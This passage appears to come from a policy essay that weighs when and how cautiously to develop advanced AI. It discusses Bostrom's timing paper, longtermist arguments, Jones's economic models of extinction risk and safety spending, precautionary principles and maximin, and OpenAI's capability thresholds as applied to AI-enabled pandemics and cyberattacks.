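Bostrom does not recommend a policy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause could push AI work into military or secret programmes, or become a permanent ban. In his preface to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also says he set aside a companion analysis that would count future people, and might never write it.

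### Consent and other replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom disown the reckless policy his calculations support. He objects that Bostrom counts only existing people and measures their well-being instead of asking what they want. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

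The comparison with surgery makes it hard to defend leaving out consent, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission. But a long pause in AI development would also impose a decision on people who are dying now and might prefer to take the risk.

Other critics wrote that counting only existing people's own years of life leaves out their wish for their children to have happy lives and for the world to continue. Bostrom answered that he does not hold the narrow view by itself, but that it may be part of a better one. In the paper, he also discusses concern for relatives, which he thinks roughly cancels out because people love their parents as well as their children. That seems right about timing within a family, but it doesn't cover a wish for humanity to survive.

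One critic pointed out that the basic model rates a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people by lottery so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be wrong for other reasons. For anyone who cares about later generations, a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse than the lottery, because the lottery's survivors could rebuild.

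### Counting people who do not exist yet

Shulman and Thornley summarise the usual argument for giving future people great weight. There may be an enormous number of them, their lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. On this view, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. Many longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-run future, accept this argument, which Bostrom did much to develop. As Häggström recalls, Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. That implies a future of at least 10 million billion people.

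A much smaller future is enough to reverse Barnett's verdict. If creating a future life is worth as much as saving a present one, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk outweighs 680 million deaths as long as more than about 60 billion people are still to be born. At roughly 130 million births a year, that would take about 460 years. The threshold is higher for misuse. A pause that removed all extinction risk from engineered pandemics for ten years would do more good than harm only if about 290 billion people were still to be born, using the tournament experts' figures, or 42 trillion, using the superforecasters'.

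These calculations assume that a pause removes risk permanently. If the pause only delays the same danger by ten years, future generations gain almost nothing from it.

Many people reject the assumption that creating a life is equivalent to saving one. If a future life counts for a hundredth as much as a present one, the 60 billion becomes 6 trillion, or about 46,000 years of births. Barnett supports this doubt with a thought experiment. In one scenario, everyone now alive gets 100 years in a utopia, then dies peacefully, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the first, although humanity ends. The example is good evidence that people care about more than humanity's survival, but it shows little about how much they care about survival, because the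 present generation fares so much better in the first scenario.

People's behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of how much they care about distant generations. Those who doubt that the public cares much cite falling birth rates and the debts that governments leave behind, while their opponents cite climate policy and rules that require nuclear waste to stay sealed for centuries.

Shulman and Thornley object on practical grounds that voters would soon remove a government that accepted the longtermist argument in full, because it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Such a government might build sealed underground colonies, pay researchers not to work on slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this. Häggström, who wants to protect future generations, has also written that he would be very uneasy if politicians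 took Bostrom's 2013 claim literally.

### More income or longer life

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, people keep using a powerful AI as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the yearly growth AI brings, δ is the yearly chance that it kills everyone, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Jones sets g at 10% and tries two values of δ, which he says are made up. At 2%, people should never start using AI. At 1%, they should use it until v, which rises as people get richer, reaches 10.

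How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses value. If every doubling of income is equally good, v rises slowly, and people should continue for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

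In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, at adoption. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the last two columns, AI also cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth, longer life | Infinite income, longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
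| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, a year of life at today's average American consumption is worth 6 units and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7, so a one-in-seven risk would cancel the gain. Jones's limit is half that, 7.1%, because incomes would have grown without AI.

The value of longer life has no such ceiling. Medicine adds years of life and extinction removes them, and an extra year is worth about as much as any other. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year, and a 1% annual chance of dying raises the total discount rate to 2%. Halving mortality lowers that rate to 1.5%, which makes the expected remaining life worth a third more. People should therefore accept an extinction risk of about 25% for the medical gain alone, even if they care very little about extra income.

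Anyone who expects AI to deliver mainly consumer goods should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to halve mortality, even if they agree on the risk. Jones notes that the poor also have more to gain from growth, so they might reasonably accept gambles that the rich would refuse. Growth also raises the dollar value of life. With a coefficient of 2, doubling an average American's consumption more than quadruples the dollar value of a year of that person's life, so a fixed dollar value per death understates the harm from attacks in a richer world.

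In this model, the effect of counting future generations depends on whether AI lengthens life. If it doesn't, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk with infinite income from 7.1% to 3.1%, at a coefficient of 2. If AI halves mortality, the limit rises to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. But the 91% depends on Jones's unusual assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. It also depends on his discounting the future at almost nothing. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

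Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people disagree. His models compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, though he notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) added the option of a pause, and according to a correction in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

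Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect the harms of misuse to come before the largest economic gains. An economy is like a chain, and growth speeds up greatly only after machines have taken over nearly all the links. An attacker needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### How much to spend on the risk

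In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks what safety is worth. The risks he considers include misuse, such as AI biochemists inventing a virus far worse than smallpox. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% mortality risk.

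Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Counting only people now alive, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If those people also care about one future generation the size of their own, the figure is 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put it at 1% of US GDP or more, over $310 billion a year.

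How much Jones's equation justifies spending to reduce misuse risk again depends on whose forecasts we use. The tournament experts' forecasts imply that engineered pandemics will add about a 0.4% chance of death over ten years, which would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. The superforecasters put the added chance at about 0.02%, which would justify no spending.

That zero is a poor argument against cheap safeguards. Jones assumes that spending 1% of a year's GDP, or $310 billion, would remove only about 0.7% of the avoidable risk. Screening orders for synthetic DNA costs far less and would probably reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic by more than 0.7%.

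Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion for specific measures. They value the benefits of their $400 billion package at $646 billion, assuming it lowers the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive. Counting only those benefits, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.08 points. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely than 0.1, which would make the total benefits more than five times the costs.

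The pandemic measures are worth their cost even without counting the risk of extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century, or a yearly risk of about 1%. Cutting that risk to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. If AI makes such pandemics more likely, the same proportional cut is worth more.

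Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to ask governments for policy based on the interests of people now alive, because voters could accept it and it would lower existential risk by almost as much as a policy built around future generations. Longtermists could then try to persuade the public to pay for additional measures such as refuges, which would do little for people now alive but could help survivors rebuild. The same reasoning doesn't automatically support a pause in AI. Shulman and Thornley count very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy, because it might deprive people now alive of cures for their diseases.

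## Precautionary reasoning as an alternative to expected value

Every calculation so far depends on a probability, and the two estimates of the yearly chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction differ by a factor of about 140. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases, which call for restraint when harm is grave and uncertain, without requiring a full expected-value calculation. Depending on the rule, the recommended response to AI misuse ranges from a few cheap safeguards to a ban on new models.

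### Weak and strong precaution

The weakest version of the precautionary principle, found in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) considers versions like this quite sensible. Under this version, a government can't refuse to require screening of synthetic DNA orders just because nobody has yet used AI to start an epidemic. Since the measures still have to be cost-effective, this version is compatible with expected value reasoning and doesn't settle whether to pause AI.

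The strong version of the precautionary principle would require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) requires near-certainty about safety when an action might cause severe global harm. Developers probably can't meet that standard. Active Site's trial with 153 novices could not rule out that language models gave them modest help, and no trial can show that none of a model's millions of users will ever succeed in carrying out an attack. Requiring near-certainty therefore amounts to banning capable models, while a lower standard would work more like a licensing requirement.

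Even a lower standard has drawbacks. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

### Choosing the best worst case

Maximin is a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. B seems the obvious choice if you know nothing about the probabilities, but you might choose A if you knew it was almost certain to pay.

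Gardiner borrows the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using maximin: nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other option could lead to something unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Sunstein would weigh how much harm caution would prevent in the worst case against how much benefit it would give up. This comparison can often be made without probabilities. He imagines a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid the possible loss, but Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably allow it.

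People can also focus on worst cases when they do know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from giving extra weight to bad outcomes whatever their probability. Someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight could accept all of Righetti's estimates and still think 12,000 expected deaths a year from rare epidemics are worse than 12,000 from a steady cause.

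### The argument for a halt

Maximin and Gardiner's conditions together give an argument for halting AI progress:

1. AI misuse could cause an unacceptable catastrophe.
2. Nobody knows how likely that is.
3. A halt would cost little by comparison.
4. A halt would avoid the catastrophe.
5. In such a situation, society should choose the option with the best worst case.

The harm is grave enough. An epidemic that kills millions is unacceptable by any ordinary standard, and a few epidemics could be far worse. Most would not end civilisation, though. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and even the tournament experts' figures imply that only about one in 25 engineered pandemics would cause extinction. The likely harm from cyberattacks is mostly financial.

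The probabilities are very uncertain but not completely unknown. Sunstein calls uncertainty "bounded" when we know only that a probability lies within some range, and he thinks regulators rarely face greater uncertainty than that. But he doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years.

When the uncertainty is bounded, a regulator can check whether a measure is worthwhile at both ends of the range. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI help starts at 1,200 a year. A safeguard that prevented half of those deaths would save 600 lives a year, worth $1.3 billion at the Forecasting Research Institute's low value of $2.2 million each. If the safeguard costs less than that per year, it is worthwhile anywhere in the range. This check makes maximin unnecessary for many decisions, but it works only if the range is believable.

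The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a halt sacrifices little. The LEAP experts expect rapid AI progress to save 1.15 million more lives a year by 2050 than slow progress, from three diseases alone. If a halt gave up even a third of that gain, more people would die each year as a result than the 305,000 at the top of Righetti's range. Rawls's cautious chooser also gives up only gains above a guaranteed minimum, but a patient dying of a disease that AI could have helped cure has no guaranteed minimum.

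Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, make a similar criticism of precautionary arguments about the climate. They think people like the precautionary principle because it seems to let them avoid difficult judgements about risk. But the principle works only if avoiding the catastrophe requires little sacrifice, and cutting emissions quickly has serious drawbacks and risks of its own.

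A halt might not avoid the worst case either. Attackers would still have published science and the open-weight models they had already downloaded, so an engineered pandemic could still kill everyone, even if a halt made that less likely. Because maximin ignores likelihood, it gives no reason to prefer a halt if extinction is the worst case with or without one. Steigleder and colleagues also point out that no single person or government chooses the world's climate policy, and that strict rules in one country can drive polluting industries abroad. A halt in one country could likewise drive AI development abroad.

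Even if all the conditions held, following maximin for every hazard could be ruinous. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other very bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. Each is expensive to prevent. If the society spends everything on the potential catastrophes, it has nothing left for the hazards that will probably happen.

The argument therefore fails to justify a general halt, but it is much stronger for narrow measures that cost little, such as screening DNA orders. It may also justify withholding a specific dangerous capability that few legitimate users need.

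### The rule against ruin

Taleb and colleagues want to reserve precaution for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as human extinction. They accept ordinary cost–benefit analysis for local or recoverable harm. By this standard, cost–benefit analysis would be appropriate for most of the epidemics in Righetti's model, and only the small chance of extinction would trigger the ban.

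They argue that small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. A gambler who repeatedly accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything has a 50% chance of ruin within about 6,900 bets. At the tournament experts' yearly extinction risk of 1 in 4,375, humanity would have a 50% chance of extinction within about 3,000 years. They also treat ruin as an infinite loss because it is permanent, so no finite benefit could justify any real chance of it.

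The point about repeated risks is a good one, especially for developers who assess each new model separately. But it depends on the risk not shrinking quickly. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year as defences improve, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss and a halt still leaves some chance of it, halting and continuing both have an infinite expected loss, so expected value can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues treat natural risks as practically zero because life has survived them for billions of years, but that reasoning doesn't cover existing AI models or engineered viruses. One could instead choose whichever option makes ruin least likely, but that requires estimating how a halt affects the probability of extinction, and the precautionary rule was supposed to work without such estimates.

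The principle's past uses are another reason to be careful with it. Taleb and colleagues called for severe limits on genetically modified organisms, and others used worst-case reasoning against nuclear power. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that both examples look badly out of date.

### Learning while waiting

Caution can also be worthwhile because it keeps options open. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Keeping a model's weights closed is such an option, because the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

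*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt a technology whose dangers it can learn about over time.

1. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster.
2. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. In their example, the chance of this is 20%, and if the danger is real, it takes 20 years on average to appear.
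3. Each year without a disaster is good news. After 20 such years, the 20% has fallen to 8.4%.
4. If disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.
5. A sector should therefore adopt the technology only once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it.

In their example, a sector should adopt when:

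N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. μ is the current belief that the danger is real, λ is the yearly chance that a real danger appears (5%), and η is the chance of being unable to switch back (50%). Damage is δ times the new technology's output, with δ ranging from one in the safest sector to five in the most dangerous, and ρ is the discount rate (4%).

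Suppose the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 20 years, the new technology produces 13% more. The expected loss is 11% of the old technology's output in the safest sector, which should adopt, and 78% in the most dangerous one, which should wait. All sectors have adopted after about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, even though the benefits are larger, because the possible damage also grows faster and a short delay sacrifices little output compared with the later gains. When the damage would be small, faster growth speeds up adoption.

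These dates are not forecasts for AI. The 20% figure is double the median answer in a survey about existential risk, to allow for less extreme misuse. The example also assumes that the new technology starts no better than the old one, so an early delay sacrifices no benefits. AI already outperforms older tools at many tasks.

The model also doesn't fit attacks very well, because in it each sector can avoid the harm by not using the technology. A hospital that refuses to use AI does nothing to stop an attacker who uses it. The model is more relevant to restrictions on particular capabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and that a well-chosen temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors is better than leaving the choice to firms. A similar policy for AI might limit advanced help with virology to vetted researchers until defences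 improve. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

One model assumes that society learns about a technology's danger equally quickly whether or not anyone adopts it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's objection that some harms become clear only when people use AI in real markets. In that case, slowing down makes sense only if the rollout is irreversible. This supports releasing closed models gradually and watching how people misuse them, but it is a poor defence of releasing dangerous open weights. Learning from use is also very slow for epidemics, since Righetti expects a lone attacker to try to cause one only about once every 18 years, even with AI help.

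Another way to learn is to make rules that regulators can change as evidence comes in. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends this approach as the default for new technologies.

### When delay also kills

The main objection to strong precaution is that it forbids every course of action. If developers have to prove that releasing a model won't lead to mass death, governments should have to prove the same about a pause. On the earlier figures, a one-year pause that delayed all the gains against tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would lead to about 1.1 million more deaths by 2050. Neither side could meet the burden of proof, which is why Sunstein calls the principle paralysing.

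Defenders reply that a postponed gain can still arrive, while an irreversible loss can't be repaired. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh similarly argues in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that people rebuild after a recession or a war, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair the damage.

This reply is persuasive about humanity as a whole, but people who die waiting for a treatment also suffer an irreversible loss. Treating their deaths as a mere postponement requires caring about humanity's survival beyond the lives of people now alive. The reply also supports a pause only to the extent that the pause reduces extinction risk, and it has little bearing on an epidemic from which humanity would recover.

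Leigh wants to keep cost–benefit analysis because it accounts for the size of the loss in a disciplined way. It can also lead to very cautious conclusions without a separate precautionary rule. He describes a model by Growiec and Prettner in which, on some assumptions, people would prefer never to develop transformative AI.

### Disasters that are merely conceivable

If any conceivable catastrophe is enough to trigger precaution, the rule can justify almost anything. It could justify halting AI progress because AI might help an attacker kill everyone, or speeding it up because a more advanced AI might be the only way to stop a future virus from killing everyone. If probabilities don't matter, the rule gives no reason to prefer one argument over the other.

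The usual remedy is to ignore threats that aren't plausible enough. The philosopher Hopster lists several versions of this requirement. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner limits precaution to realistic outcomes, and Carter and Peterson propose a *de minimis* rule for ignoring risks below some minimum.

A numerical minimum is clear but hard to justify. If the minimum were 1 in 100,000 a year, the rule would require precaution under the tournament experts' estimate of extinction risk but not under the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 625,000. The outcome would then depend on the disagreement the rule was meant to avoid. A developer could also avoid the rule by spreading the risk over many models, each below the minimum.

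Requiring a credible explanation of how the harm would happen avoids some of these problems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a danger only if it can identify a plausible causal path to severe harm. The harm must also be measurable, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. AI-enabled epidemics easily meet the plausibility requirement, because natural viruses have killed millions and scientists can make some viruses in the laboratory. Extinction is harder to explain, since an attacker would need a pathogen far more dangerous than any that has caused a known epidemic. But a plausible explanation doesn't show how likely the harm is, and a detailed story can make an unlikely disaster seem more likely than it is.

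### Limits on tolerable risk

Engineers and governments often take a middle course and decide in advance how much risk to tolerate. This limit allows some chance of disaster, which maximin does not, but it rules out any greater risk, even when an expected-value calculation would find that the benefits outweigh it.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the *hundreds* of billions of dollars. Righetti compares the AI scenario with this definition, but the report's summary gives it as $100 billion. The 12,000 added deaths a year in Righetti's scenario meet the definition, though their value of about $100 billion is below the economic threshold.

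The comparison is also misleading because OpenAI's definition describes an outcome without its probability, so it can't be used to judge whether a risk is too high. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people counts as severe harm whether it happens once in ten years or once in a million years. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, covers smaller events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Under this framework, the company considers probability when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, but it doesn't set a numerical limit.

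OpenAI bases its safeguard requirements on what its models can do. A model with "High" capability requires safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also requires them during development. The 2025 framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified good enough safeguards.

OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The company then released it with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes. OpenAI treated doubt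 as a reason for caution, as the strong principle recommends, but it judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

Dam safety guidelines include probabilities. A common US guideline is that a dam should cause no more than 0.001 expected deaths a year, and that nobody living below it should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by its failure. Righetti's 12,000 deaths are 12 million times the limit on expected deaths. But spread over the world's population, they add only about 1.5 in a million to each person's yearly risk, far below the individual limit. The limit on expected deaths is meant for a single dam, so it is probably too strict for a technology used around the world. The individual limit is too lenient, because it would allow more than 800,000 deaths a year if applied to everyone in the world.

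MIT Sloan quotes Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, as saying nuclear power and aviation would not tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe. That is surely true of deadly accidents, but the Delphi study behind his remark also counts $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. Those industries' accident limits can't show whether a 10% chance of such losses is tolerable.

The UK's National Risk Register ranks dangers by likelihood and impact to help people prepare for them, but it doesn't forbid risks above a certain level. Righetti finds that AI help would move epidemics caused by lone attackers into a more worrying category. He recommends targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

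A useful limit on AI misuse would specify both the size of the harm and how much AI may raise its probability. Suppose regulators allowed AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. By the 2025 biosecurity survey's figures, AI that helps half of non-experts make influenza virus would add 0.95 points without safeguards, far above the limit, and 0.1 points with them, just within it.
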